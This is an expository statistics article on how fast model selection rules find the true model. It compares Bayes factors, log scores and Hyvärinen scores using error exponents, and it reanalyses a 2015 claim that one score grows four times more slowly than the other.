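# How fast model selection rules find the true model: log scores, Bayes factors and likelihood ratios

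## Models, scores and what it means to converge

Model selection means using data to decide which of several candidate statistical models produced them. Some selection rules compare how closely the models fit the data, others compare how well the models forecast, and others compute the probability of each model given the data. A rule is consistent if its probability of selecting the true model approaches one as the sample grows, and *Stochastic Bayes factors* (2026) treats consistency as the minimum requirement for a reasonable procedure. Consistency only describes the limit, so two consistent rules can need very different amounts of data before their choices are reliable. Comparing their speeds requires care because statisticians use "rate" for at least three different things.

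### Two models for one mean

A model is a family of probability distributions for the data, indexed by parameters. Take n independent measurements, and two models of them:

- M0: each measurement follows N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
- M1: each measurement follows N(θ,1), with the mean θ unknown.

A treatment's average effect could be either exactly zero (M0) or some unknown amount θ (M1). M0 has no free parameter, so it is a single distribution. M1 contains one distribution for every value of θ, and setting θ = 0 gives M0. The models are therefore nested, meaning the smaller is a special case of the larger.

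The sample mean contains all the information the data give about θ. Let z be √n times the sample mean. If M0 is true, z has a standard normal distribution at every sample size. If the true mean is a nonzero θ, z still has variance 1, but its mean is θ√n, which moves further from zero as n grows.

Because the models are nested, M1 also includes N(0,1), so both models are true when the data come from that distribution. By convention, the right answer is then the simplest true model, M0. Selecting M1 in this case is an overfitting error, and selecting M0 when only M1 is true is an underfitting error.

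### From likelihood ratios to Bayes factors

A likelihood ratio is the probability density of the data under one distribution divided by their density under another. For a particular θ against zero, it is exp(θ√n·z − nθ²/2). If the data come from N(θ,1), the logarithm of this ratio has expected value nθ²/2, or θ²/2 per measurement. This expected log ratio per measurement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how fast one can distinguish two distributions as data accumulate. At θ = 0.5 it is 0.125.

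The likelihood ratio of M1 to M0 depends on θ, which is unknown. One option is to plug in the best-fitting value, the sample mean, which gives the maximised likelihood ratio exp(z²/2). This ratio is never below one, because M1 always fits at least as well as M0, even when M0 is true. A rule that picked the better-fitting model would therefore almost always pick M1.

The other remedy is to average. Put a prior distribution on θ, and average the density of the data over it; the result is M1's marginal likelihood. M0 has nothing to average over, so its marginal likelihood is just its density. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods, and with the prior N(0,1) on θ it works out as

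B = (n+1)^(−1/2) · exp( (z²/2) · n/(n+1) ).

For large n this is close to the maximised likelihood ratio divided by √n. The division by √n comes from averaging the likelihood over the prior, because most values of θ under the prior fit the data badly, and more of them do so as n grows. Multiplying the prior odds on M1 by B gives the posterior odds, so someone who starts at even odds selects M1 when B exceeds one.

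### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule is a penalty for a probability forecast, computed once the outcome is known. It is proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution, so a forecaster who wants a low penalty has no reason to misreport. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, call the rule strictly proper when only the true distribution achieves that minimum.

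The best-known example is the log score, which is the negative logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome. For a normal forecast N(μ,σ²) and outcome x, it equals ½log(2πσ²) + (x−μ)²/(2σ²). A forecast's expected penalty exceeds that of the true distribution by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is positive unless the two are equal, so the log score is strictly proper.

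The Hyvärinen score uses derivatives instead. For a single outcome it is twice the second derivative of the log density plus the square of the first derivative, both at the point x. A normal log density has slope −(x−μ)/σ² and second derivative −1/σ², so the score of a normal forecast is

((x−μ)² − 2σ²) / σ⁴.

The score can be negative, which is harmless because only differences between forecasts matter. (Some papers, including the one just named, use half this quantity.) A useful property is that the score doesn't depend on constant factors in the density. Multiplying a density by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm, and differentiation removes it. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that one can therefore compute the score without knowing the constant that makes the density integrate to one.

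That matters for Bayesian model selection when the prior is very spread out. *Bayesian model comparison with the Hyvärinen score* (Shao, Jacob and colleagues, 2017) shows that, for fixed data, the total log score of the normal model M1 increases without limit as the prior's standard deviation grows. An analyst could therefore make the Bayes factor reject M1 on any data set by choosing a vague enough prior. The total Hyvärinen score approaches a finite value instead.

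### The log Bayes factor is a difference of log scores

The chain rule of probability splits the joint density of the data into a product: the density of the first measurement, times the density of the second given the first, times the density of the third given the first two, and so on. Each factor is the density the model's forecast gave the next measurement. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum of log scores. This sum is called the prequential log score (from "predictive" and "sequential"), and it equals minus the log marginal likelihood. M0's total minus M1's total is log B. *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) starts from this reading of the Bayes factor.

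Suppose, for example, that three measurements are 1, 2 and 0. M0 forecasts N(0,1) every time. M1, with the prior N(0,1), updates its forecast after each measurement. After t measurements with sum s, its forecast for the next one is normal with mean s/(t+1) and variance 1 + 1/(t+1).

| Next measurement | M1's forecast | Log score of M0 | Log score of M1 | M0 minus M1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N(0, 2) | 1.419 | 1.516 | −0.097 |
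| 2 | N(0.5, 1.5) | 2.919 | 1.872 | 1.047 |
| 0 | N(1, 1.33) | 0.919 | 1.438 | −0.519 |
| Total, before rounding | | 5.257 | 4.825 | 0.432 |

With n = 3 and z² = 3, the formula for B directly gives B = ½·exp(9/8) = 1.54, and its logarithm is 0.432. Fong and Holmes (2019) point out in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that the order of the data does not matter. If the same measurements are entered as 0, 2, 1, every line of the table changes, but the total difference is still 0.432.

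If "log score" means the prequential log score with forecasts averaged over the posterior, it is the same criterion as the Bayes factor, and the two choose the same model on every data set. They can differ only when the forecasts are made another way, for instance by plugging in a single estimate of θ, or by forecasting each measurement from all the others, as leave-one-out cross-validation does.

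Adding up the scores of the one-step forecasts gives a prequential score, while applying the multivariate version of the rule once to the joint forecast of all the data gives a batch score. The two always agree for the log score, but they can differ for the Hyvärinen score, whose prequential total can also depend on the order of the data. M1's prequential Hyvärinen score is −2.02 on the measurements 1, 2, 0 and −1.99 on the reordered data, while its batch score is −2.31. These gaps are small, but Shao and colleagues warn that the batch version is generally not consistent.

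### Consistent in what sense

For M0 and M1, consistency requires that, as n grows, the probability of an overfitting error goes to zero when M0 is true and the probability of an underfitting error goes to zero for every fixed θ other than zero. A conventional significance test, which selects M1 when z lies outside ±1.96, is not consistent, because its probability of an overfitting error is 5% whether n is 100 or 1,000,000.

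A second definition of consistency, given for Bayes factors in *Bayes Factor Consistency* (Chib and Kuffner, 2016), requires the Bayes factor to go to infinity or to zero, in probability, depending on which model is true. With two fixed models, this is enough for consistent selection, because the probability that the Bayes factor favors the true model tends to one. It is not enough when the number of candidate models grows with the sample size. Every pairwise comparison can favor the true model in the limit while that model's posterior probability goes to zero, because its many rivals together hold nearly all the probability.

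Chib and Kuffner add that convergence of this kind is pointwise, not uniform, which means that no single sample size is large enough for every θ. If θ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, z centres on 1, and the Bayes factor above wrongly selects M0 in about 98% of samples. It will eventually select the true model, but only with a much larger sample.

### Three things called a rate

The first is the growth of the criterion. When M0 is true, the expected value of log B is −1.81 at n = 100 and −4.11 at n = 10,000. When θ = 0.5, it rises by about one for every eight measurements. *Occam Factor for Gaussian Models With Unknown Variance Structure* (2021) describes the same pattern for a wider class of models, where the criterion rises linearly when the larger model is true and falls logarithmically when the smaller one is. A claim published in 2015 that a score grows four times more slowly than its rival is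 about this kind of growth.

The second is how the probability of a wrong choice falls as n grows. B exceeds one exactly when z² exceeds (1 + 1/n)·log(n+1), so an overfitting error requires z to lie outside ±2.16 at n = 100 and outside ±3.04 at n = 10,000. Under M0, z is standard normal, so these errors happen 3.1% and 0.24% of the time, respectively.

The third is that the true model's posterior probability approaches one. If M0 and M1 start at even odds, M0 is true, and the sample has the median value of z², the posterior probability of M1 is 11% at n = 100 and 1.2% at n = 10,000.

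Published rates for Bayes factors usually belong to the first or third kind. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) gives the order n^(−1/2) for the Bayes factor in favour of the alternative when the null hypothesis is true and the prior is ordinary, and *Consistency of Bayes factors for linear models* (2025) gives n^(−p/2) for p extra parameters. The posterior figures above are consistent with the n^(−1/2) rate, since a hundred times as much data reduces the posterior probability of the wrong model to about a tenth. The error probability fell somewhat faster over the same range, by a factor of 13.

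Of the three, the second describes how fast a rule finds the true model. The first does not, because rescaling the criterion changes its growth rate without changing which model it selects. For example, 2 log B grows twice as fast as log B but has the same sign on every data set, so both select the same model every time. A criterion's growth rate means little unless it is compared with the size of the criterion's random fluctuations, and the growth rates of two different scoring rules can't be compared directly because the rules don't share a unit.

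The posterior probability is a better guide to the chance of selecting a wrong model. Rossell (2018), in *Concentration of posterior probabilities and normalized L0 criteria in regression*, proves that if we select the model with the highest posterior probability, the chance that it is wrong is at most twice the expected total posterior probability of the wrong models. We can select a wrong model only if the true model has posterior probability of one half or less, which means the wrong models have a total of at least one half. Since this total is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that the probability of it reaching one half is at most twice its mean.

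The bound always holds but can be very loose. When M0 is true and n = 100, the expected posterior probability of M1 is about 16%, so the bound allows an error rate of 31%, ten times the actual 3.1%. If the expected posterior probability of the wrong model falls fast, the error rate must too, but a slow fall doesn't imply that errors also fall slowly. Every rule also has an error rate, including a rule built on the Hyvärinen score, which gives no posterior probability.

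### Exponential and polynomial decline

An error probability can shrink polynomially, like a power of n such as 1/√n or 1/n, or exponentially, roughly like exp(−cn) for some positive c. The constant c is called the error exponent. Any decline slower than every exponential, including any polynomial decline, has error exponent zero.

| n | 1/√n | 1/n | exp(−n/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.1 | 0.905 |
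| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.368 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.000045 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4 × 10^(−44) |

The exponential column starts out worst. It drops below 1/√n only at about n = 280 and below 1/n at about n = 650, so a rule with a positive exponent can still perform poorly in a small sample. Beyond that, the exponential error is smaller than both, and its advantage keeps growing. Dividing the error by ten takes about 230 more measurements under exp(−n/100), whatever the current sample size, but under 1/√n it takes a sample 100 times as large.

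## The 2015 claim that the score grows four times more slowly

The claim came out of an argument about priors. In 2015 *Bayesian Analysis* published three comments and a rejoinder alongside Dawid and Musio's article, which proposed replacing the log marginal likelihood with a different proper score. One comment reported that the new score tends to infinity about four times more slowly than the Bayes factor. This roughly matches the plotted curves, but the factor of four comes mostly from the noise variance in the simulations and has no bearing on how often either method finds the true model.

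### Why replace the log score at all

Dawid and Musio wanted a method that works with improper priors, which are prior densities with an infinite integral. A common example is the flat prior, which gives every value of θ the same density c. Nothing in the problem determines c. With a flat prior on M1, the Bayes factor against M0 is

c · √(2π/n) · exp(z²/2),

so doubling c doubles the apparent evidence for M1. The Hyvärinen score doesn't depend on c.

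Their main application was the normal linear model, in which each measurement is a weighted sum of known regressors plus normal noise with variance σ². If the model has p unknown weights (coefficients) with a flat prior and σ² is known, its batch Hyvärinen score is

(R − 2(n−p)σ²) / σ⁴,

where R is the residual sum of squares, the total squared distance between the data and the best fit.

### What the simulations plotted

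In *A discussion of "Bayesian model selection based on proper scoring rules"*, Grazian, Masiani and Robert (2015) welcomed a method that allows improper priors but worried about calibration, because it is hard to know how much evidence a score difference represents. They also simulated linear models with a noise variance of 10, several prior variances and samples of up to 1,000 measurements.

One simulation compared two models with a single regressor each, where the true model's coefficient was 1. Another compared a true model with six regressors, all with coefficient 1, to a nested rival with only the first three. The 2015 paper plotted the log Bayes factor and the difference of scores against n for both simulations, and concluded that the "log proper scoring rule" was "approximately four times slower, all priors being equal".

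The name is confusing, because the difference of prequential log scores is the log Bayes factor itself. The slower curve was the difference of Hyvärinen scores, apparently in the batch version. (Dawid and Musio were puzzled that this version performed so well in the simulations, since it is not consistent.)

Dawid and Musio (2015), in their *Rejoinder*, objected that one can't compare the absolute values of different scoring rules, because one can multiply a score by a positive constant "without any consequence for model comparison". This is correct, but it doesn't explain the factor of four.

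### The factor is mostly the noise variance

Take two linear models with the same known σ² and the same number of coefficients. Let ΔR be the residual sum of squares of the wrong model minus that of the true one. The terms in 2(n−p)σ² cancel, so the difference in Hyvärinen scores is ΔR/σ⁴. The log of the maximised likelihood ratio is ΔR/(2σ²), and the log Bayes factor is close to this in large samples. Dividing the score difference by the log likelihood ratio gives

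2/σ².

At σ² = 10 this is one fifth, close to the reported quarter. The table shows how the single-regressor comparison changes with the noise variance. It assumes uncorrelated regressors with mean square 1, so ΔR has expected value n.

| Noise variance σ² | Expected log likelihood ratio, n = 1,000 | Expected score difference, n = 1,000 | Score difference relative to log likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
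| 1 | 500 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 250 | 250 | 1 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 1/5 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.1 | 1/50 |

If Grazian and colleagues had set σ² to 2, their curves would have coincided. With σ² = 1, the score would have grown twice as fast as the criterion they compared it with.

In the nested simulation, the ratio should be closer to a quarter. The penalty for the true model's three extra coefficients lowers the log Bayes factor by about (3/2)·log n, but it lowers the batch score difference by only 6/σ², or 0.6. With the same kind of regressors and a prior variance equal to the noise variance, the expected log Bayes factor is 3.5 times the expected score difference at n = 100, 4.1 times at n = 200 and 4.7 times at n = 1,000. "Approximately four" is a fair description of curves like these.

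Dawid and Musio already showed in the original article that the expected Hyvärinen difference between two normal distributions is at least 2/σ² times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where σ² is the variance of the wrong distribution. It is exactly 2/σ² times the divergence when the variances are equal. The same factor appears when two nested models are both true. The prequential Hyvärinen score then favours the smaller model by about (log n)/σ² per extra parameter, compared with ½·log n for the log Bayes factor.

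Even the factor of 2 is a convention, since Dawid and Musio say in a footnote that they doubled Hyvärinen's original formula for convenience. Without the doubling, the score in the single-regressor simulation would have grown ten times more slowly, instead of five.

How fast the score grows relative to the log likelihood ratio also depends on the unit of measurement. A variance of 10 square metres is 100,000 square centimetres, so recording the same data in centimetres would make the score grow 50,000 times more slowly than the log likelihood ratio. In kilometres it would grow 200,000 times faster. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, call a scoring rule homogeneous if a change of unit multiplies its expected value by a fixed power of the conversion factor. Such a rule ranks forecasts the same way in any unit. The Hyvärinen score is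 homogeneous, with a power of −2. A change of unit only adds a constant to the log score, and the constant cancels when we subtract one model's score from another's.

Other simulations could have supported the opposite claim, that the score grows faster. Shao and colleagues compared a normal model with unknown mean and variance 1 against one with mean 0 and unknown variance. When the data came from N(1,1), the score difference grew by 0.5 per measurement and the log Bayes factor by about 0.35. When the data came from N(0,5), they grew by 3.2 and about 1.2. Shao and colleagues drew both curves on the same plots, as Grazian and colleagues had, but warned readers not to compare the values directly.

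### Turning a score into a Bayes factor

Rescaling is harmless as long as we only ask which model has the lower score. It matters as soon as someone wants to know how strong the evidence is. Katzfuss and Bhattacharya (2015), in *Comment on Article by Dawid and Musio*, considered a "pseudo-Bayes factor" that puts a general score in place of the log marginal likelihood. With scores counted as penalties, the factor in favour of M1 is

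exp(λ · (score of M0 − score of M1)),

where λ is a positive constant. Any λ leaves the score proper, so propriety can't tell us which one to use.

For the three measurements 1, 2 and 0 from the earlier example, M0's prequential Hyvärinen score is −1 and M1's is −2.02, so M1's score is better by 1.02. At even prior odds, the pseudo-posterior probability of M1 rises from 53% with λ = 0.1 to 74% with λ = 1 and 99.996% with λ = 10. The ordinary Bayes factor gives 61%.

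The constant λ also changes the apparent rate of convergence. When M0 is true, its prequential Hyvärinen score beats M1's by about log n, so the pseudo-Bayes factor for M1 shrinks like n^(−λ). Setting λ = ½ gives the familiar n^(−1/2), and λ = 5 gives n^(−5). An analyst could therefore report any polynomial rate by changing λ, while still selecting the same model on every data set.

Dawid and Musio were "a little dubious" about pseudo-Bayes factors. If the data are lengths, the Hyvärinen score has units of one over length squared, so λ would need units of length squared to cancel them. On calibration more generally, they replied that a proper scoring rule is already a loss function, and that someone with a specific decision problem should use the scoring rule that corresponds to that problem. That is a good answer when the losses from the decision are known, but it doesn't help a scientist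 who only wants to know which model is true.

For normal models with known variance, a natural choice is λ = σ²/2, which cancels the factor 2/σ². It has the right units, and for two fixed normal distributions with equal variance it makes the pseudo-Bayes factor equal to the likelihood ratio. Wu, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models*, use a more general condition that leads to the same value. Their algorithm adds up Hyvärinen score differences, multiplied by λ, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. A larger λ detects a real change sooner but causes more false alarms, as a lower threshold would. Their condition is that the average of exp(λ × score difference) must be at most one before the change. The average of a likelihood ratio before the change is exactly one, and for normal distributions with equal variance the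 largest λ that meets the condition is σ²/2.

There is one construction in which λ does change the selected model. Jewson and Rossell (2021), in *General Bayesian Loss Function Selection and the use of Improper Models*, compute the total Hyvärinen score at each parameter value, take exp(−score), and average the result over the prior. The ratio of two such averages is their analogue of the Bayes factor. They prove that it moves exponentially fast towards the model closer to the truth, and that it favours the smaller model at a polynomial rate when both are equally close. For p extra parameters the polynomial rate is n^(−p/2), as for ordinary Bayes factors with ordinary priors. (Their method requires proper priors, so it gives up the advantage that motivated Dawid and Musio.)

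Multiplying the score by a larger λ before averaging increases the reward for a better fit but leaves the penalty of ½·log n per parameter almost unchanged. For M0 and M1 with the prior N(0,1), λ = ½ reproduces the ordinary Bayes factor exactly. Jewson and Rossell's formula has no multiplier, which is equivalent to λ = 1. An overfitting error then occurs when z is outside ±1.63 at n = 100, or outside ±2.23 at n = 10,000. The probabilities of this error are 10.3% and 2.6%, compared with 3.1% and 0.24% for the ordinary Bayes factor. Underfitting errors are rarer with λ = 1. The Bayes factors of the two rules share the rate n^(−1/2), but their overfitting error probabilities shrink at quite different speeds.

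Statisticians usually call this constant the learning rate, and they are still working on how to set it. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) explains that the probability model fixes the scale of the log likelihood in ordinary Bayesian inference, whereas a general loss needs calibration. It describes one method that chooses the learning rate so that the spread of the posterior matches the sampling variability of the estimate. In M1 this gives λ = ½ again, if we ignore the prior's small contribution. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) is a more recent attempt at the same problem. Many of these methods aim to describe uncertainty about parameters accurately, which is a different goal from making few selection errors.

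### Equal variances give equal error rates

The third comment, by Hans and Peruggia (2015), in *Comment on Article by Dawid and Musio*, contains what we need to settle the question of speed. They wrote out how much a single measurement x adds to each score difference when two models P and Q make normal forecasts. If both forecasts have variance τ², the contributions are

- log score: ((x − μ_Q)² − (x − μ_P)²) / (2τ²)
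- Hyvärinen score: ((x − μ_Q)² − (x − μ_P)²) / τ⁴

where μ_P and μ_Q are the forecast means. The second is always 2/τ² times the first. If τ² stays the same throughout the data, the totals have the same ratio and therefore the same sign, so both scores select the same model on every data set. This holds for independent measurements with two fixed means. It also holds for some time series, such as two models that forecast each value as a different fraction of the previous one, with equal noise variance.

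Suppose the candidates are N(0,10) and N(1,10), one of them is true, and n = 100. In the differences below, positive values favour the true distribution.

| | Log likelihood ratio | Hyvärinen score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 5 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 3.16 | 0.63 |
| Expected value divided by standard deviation | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Probability of selecting the wrong distribution | 5.7% | 5.7% |

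The Hyvärinen difference grows at a fifth of the speed, but its random fluctuations are also a fifth of the size. With flat priors, the same is true for the single-regressor models that Grazian and colleagues simulated. Both the maximised likelihood ratio and the batch score then select the model with the smaller residual sum of squares, so the batch score's slower growth causes no extra errors.

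This argument relies on a cut-off of zero. Hans and Peruggia asked what justifies that cut-off for the Hyvärinen score, given that for the log score it corresponds to even prior odds and equal losses from the two kinds of error. Dawid and Musio answered that it is natural to choose the model that has forecast best so far, and that another fixed cut-off would not affect consistency. Zero has the practical advantage of not changing when the score is rescaled. By contrast, if a difference of at least 3 is required for both scores, choosing a model by the Hyvärinen score takes five times as much evidence as choosing by the log score when σ² = 10.

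Multiplying a score by a constant can't turn linear growth into logarithmic growth, so comparing the order of growth in n is meaningful if both criteria are totals. Diao, Banerjee and Tarokh (2024), in *Large Deviation Analysis of Score-based Hypothesis Testing*, divide the total Hyvärinen score by n. Their criterion therefore settles at a constant instead of growing, but it selects the same distribution at a cut-off of zero. Neither rescaling changes the ratio of the expected score difference to its standard deviation, which determines the error probability when the difference is approximately normal.

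The error probability is also still used. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) introduces an error rate as another way to compare scoring rules, and notes that in some samples a model that did not generate the data gets the lowest score.

The two scores can differ in which models they choose. When the forecast variances are unequal, the factor 2/τ² no longer applies, and one rule can need more data than the other. Grazian and colleagues also reported a more serious failure, which attracted much less attention than the factor of four. When they generated data from a Pareto distribution, which is skewed and has a sharp lower limit, the Hyvärinen method often selected a normal model, while the Bayes factor always selected the right one.

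A short calculation suggests why. A Pareto density is proportional to x^(−α−1) above its lower limit, so its Hyvärinen score is (α+1)(α+3)/x², which is positive for every outcome. A normal forecast with the correct mean and variance v has an expected score of −1/v, which is negative. Lower scores are better, so the normal model scores better on average even though it is false, and more data makes the wrong choice more certain. The Hyvärinen score is proper only under conditions on how densities behave at the edge of their range. The Pareto density does not meet these conditions because it drops abruptly to zero at its lower limit, and no choice of λ can fix this.

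## Choosing between two fully specified distributions

When both candidates are single distributions, P and Q, there is no parameter to estimate and no prior to average over. The Bayes factor is then the likelihood ratio, and the log score always selects the same model. The best achievable speed is known exactly in this case, so we can calculate how much slower other scoring rules are.

### Why no rule beats the likelihood ratio

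A rule can wrongly select Q when P is true, with probability α, or P when Q is true, with probability β. A likelihood ratio rule selects Q whenever the density of the data under Q is more than c times their density under P, where c is a fixed cut-off. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that this rule gives the best trade-off between the two errors. By their result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, any other rule with the same or a smaller α has a β at least as large.

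The proof uses the weighted sum cα + β. Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of the whole data set x under P and Q. Each x contributes c·p(x) to the sum if the rule selects Q, and q(x) if it selects P. The likelihood ratio rule minimizes the sum because it selects Q exactly when q(x) > c·p(x), and so takes the smaller contribution at every x. No other rule has a smaller sum, so any rule whose α is no larger must have a β that is no smaller.

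Setting c = 1 shows that selecting the distribution with the higher likelihood minimises α + β. The argument doesn't depend on the sample size, so the result holds for every n, including n = 1. *Diffusion-Based Hypothesis Testing and Change-Point Detection* (2025) also describes the lemma as holding for all sample sizes and all error levels. At even prior odds, the average error probability is half of α + β, so no other rule has a lower one. Prior odds of three to one on P would only change c from 1 to 3.

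The lemma doesn't imply that a likelihood ratio test has both a smaller α and a smaller β than every other rule. A rule that always selects P has α = 0, the lowest possible value, but its β is 1.

### How fast the errors shrink

When the candidates are N(0,1) and N(μ,1), with μ > 0, the higher-likelihood rule selects N(μ,1) if the sample mean exceeds μ/2. For a sample of size n, the probability of each error is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −μ√n/2. This probability shrinks exponentially in n, and a general bound gives the exponent.

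The smaller of two positive numbers a and b is never more than a^(1−s)·b^s, for any s between 0 and 1. The minimum of α + β is the integral of the smaller of p(x) and q(x). For independent measurements with single-measurement densities p₁ and q₁, it follows that

α + β ≤ ( ∫ p₁^(1−s) · q₁^s )^n.

Taking the s that makes the right-hand side smallest gives α + β ≤ exp(−nC), where

C = max over s of −log ∫ p₁^(1−s) · q₁^s.

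C is called the Chernoff information. For the two normal distributions, the quantity to maximise is s(1−s)μ²/2, which peaks at s = ½, so C = μ²/8. Cramér's theorem, a result about how rarely averages are far from their expected values, shows that the true exponent is no larger. Roughly, an error happens when the sample looks as if it came from N(μ/2,1), halfway between the candidates, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that distribution to either candidate is also μ²/8.

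The prior odds don't affect this exponent as long as they stay fixed and both distributions have positive prior probability. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state the problem in terms of the average error under any such prior.

If we instead hold α at a fixed level, such as 5%, and let β fall as fast as it can, then by Stein's lemma β has exponent K(P,Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence computed with P as the true distribution. When P is true, the total log ratio log(p/q) averages nK(P,Q), with fluctuations of order √n. A rule that selects P only when the total is above nK(P,Q) − b√n therefore has α of at most 5% for a suitable constant b. On the data sets where this rule selects P, q is at most exp(−nK(P,Q) + b√n) times p, so their total probability under Q is at most that factor. No rule can have a larger exponent, because any rule with α = 5% must select P on most of the data sets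 that are typical of P, and on these q is not much smaller than the same factor times p.

For N(0,1) against N(μ,1), this exponent is μ²/2, four times the Chernoff information. This factor of four is unrelated to the one reported in 2015. With μ = 0.5, the Chernoff information is 0.031, this exponent is 0.125, and the error probabilities are as follows.

| n | Higher likelihood: either error | 5% rule: error when N(0,1) is true | 5% rule: error when N(0.5,1) is true |
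|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62% | 5% | 0.040% |
| 200 | 0.020% | 5% | 3 × 10^(−8) |
| 400 | 3 × 10^(−7) | 5% | 3 × 10^(−17) |

Like any test at a fixed level, the 5% rule is not consistent. If α instead falls like 1/n, the rule becomes consistent and β keeps the larger exponent, μ²/2. Two consistent rules can therefore make very different trade-offs between how fast α falls and how fast β falls. With Bayes factors for models with free parameters, one error probability also falls faster than the other.

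The exponent alone gives a poor estimate of the error probability. At n = 100, exp(−nμ²/8) is 4.4%, seven times the exact probability, which contains an extra factor that shrinks roughly like 1/√n. Exponents are better suited to comparing rules. If one rule has twice the exponent of another, it needs about half as much data to reach the same very small error probability.

### A consistent rule that is slower in any unit

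With equal variances, the Hyvärinen score made the same selections as the log score. For N(0,1) against N(0,4) it doesn't. A measurement x adds these amounts to the case for N(0,4):

- log score: 0.375x² − 0.693
- Hyvärinen score: 0.9375x² − 1.5

Both rules compare the sample mean of x² with a cut-off. The log score selects N(0,4) over N(0,1) when the mean exceeds (8/3)·log 2 ≈ 1.848, and the Hyvärinen score does so when it exceeds 1.6. Both cut-offs lie between the expected values of x², which are 1 under N(0,1) and 4 under N(0,4), so both rules are consistent.

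The sum of the x² divided by the true variance v has a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. The probability that the mean of x² ends up on the wrong side of a cut-off a has exponent

½ · (a/v − 1 − log(a/v)).

At the likelihood ratio rule's cutoff, a = 1.848, the error exponent is 0.117 for both v = 1 and v = 4, which is the Chernoff information. At the Hyvärinen rule's cutoff, a = 1.6, it is 0.065 for v = 1 and 0.158 for v = 4. The Hyvärinen rule therefore needs 0.117/0.065, or about 1.8, times as much data to make its more likely error as rare as the likelihood ratio rule's errors.

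| n | Rule | Error when N(0,1) is true | Error when N(0,4) is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Log score | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 20 | Hyvärinen score | 4.3% | 0.81% |
| 50 | Log score | 0.025% | 0.040% |
| 50 | Hyvärinen score | 0.45% | 0.005% |

The larger of the Hyvärinen rule's two error rates falls to 0.026% at n = 90, about what the log score reaches at n = 50, so the rule again needs about 1.8 times as many observations. Rescaling the score or changing the unit of measurement doesn't affect which distribution the rule selects, so neither can remove this gap.

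*Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* (Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues, 2019) approximates such error rates by treating the total log likelihood ratio as normally distributed. This is convenient for moderate probabilities but unreliable for exponents. Here it would give exponents of 0.180 and 0.072 for the log score, when both are 0.117.

The Hyvärinen score's worse error shrinks more slowly than the log score's, even though the Hyvärinen difference grows faster whichever distribution is true. When N(0,1) is true, the Hyvärinen difference grows by 0.56 per measurement and the log score difference by 0.32. When N(0,4) is true, they grow by 2.25 and 0.81.

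We can compare growth rates if we fix the unit, for example by requiring a criterion to be an e-variable. This is a non-negative statistic whose average is at most one when P is true, so large values are evidence against P. As *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) notes, the likelihood ratio is the e-variable with the largest expected logarithm when Q is true. Its expected logarithm grows by 0.807 per measurement when P is N(0,1). We have to multiply the Hyvärinen difference by 0.342 or less to turn it into the logarithm of an e-variable. At 0.342 it grows by only 0.770 per measurement, so its apparent lead was due to its unit.

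The loss depends on how different the variances are. For N(0,1) against N(0,v), the log score's cut-off is v·log(v)/(v−1) and the Hyvärinen score's is 2v/(v+1).

| v | Log score cut-off | Hyvärinen cut-off | Log score exponent | Hyvärinen score's smaller exponent | Data needed, relative to log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.21 | 1.098 | 1.095 | 0.0023 | 0.0021 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 1.386 | 1.333 | 0.030 | 0.023 | 1.3 |
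| 4 | 1.848 | 1.600 | 0.117 | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 4.652 | 1.980 | 1.057 | 0.149 | 7.1 |

### What a different cut-off can repair

Since both rules depend on the data only through the mean of x², the Hyvärinen rule is a likelihood ratio rule with an odd cut-off. It selects N(0,4) whenever the likelihood ratio in favour of N(0,4) exceeds exp(−0.093n). Someone who started with prior odds of exp(0.093n) on N(0,4) would make the same choice. Those odds are about 100 to one at n = 50 and 11,000 to one at n = 100.

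We can repair the rule by selecting N(0,4) only when the total Hyvärinen difference exceeds 0.233n, which moves the cut-off for the mean of x² to 1.848. A constant cut-off doesn't help, because its effect vanishes as n grows. For example, requiring a difference of at least 3 moves the cut-off for the mean of x² from 1.6 to only 1.6 + 3.2/n. In their reply to Hans and Peruggia, Dawid and Musio observed that, even after rescaling, the two total scores differ by a constant times n when the variances are unequal. They correctly showed that this doesn't threaten consistency, but it does change the exponents.

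The missing term comes from the normalising constants, which the Hyvärinen score is designed to leave out. The constant for N(0,4) is half that for N(0,1), so the likelihood ratio contains a factor of 2^(−n), which produces the log 2 in the cut-off. Diao and colleagues point out that unknown constants needn't rule out a likelihood ratio test. The constants contribute only a factor raised to the power n, which can be absorbed into the cut-off, and simulating data from one of the distributions is enough to set that cut-off. The Hyvärinen score is more useful when even the unnormalised densities are unknown, as with neural networks that learn only the derivatives of a log density.

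With several variables, changing the cut-off may not be enough. Suppose the candidates are multivariate normal distributions with means 0 and μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. At a cut-off of zero, both errors have exponent

- likelihood ratio: μᵀΣ⁻¹μ / 8
- Hyvärinen score: (μᵀΣ⁻²μ)² / (8 μᵀΣ⁻³μ).

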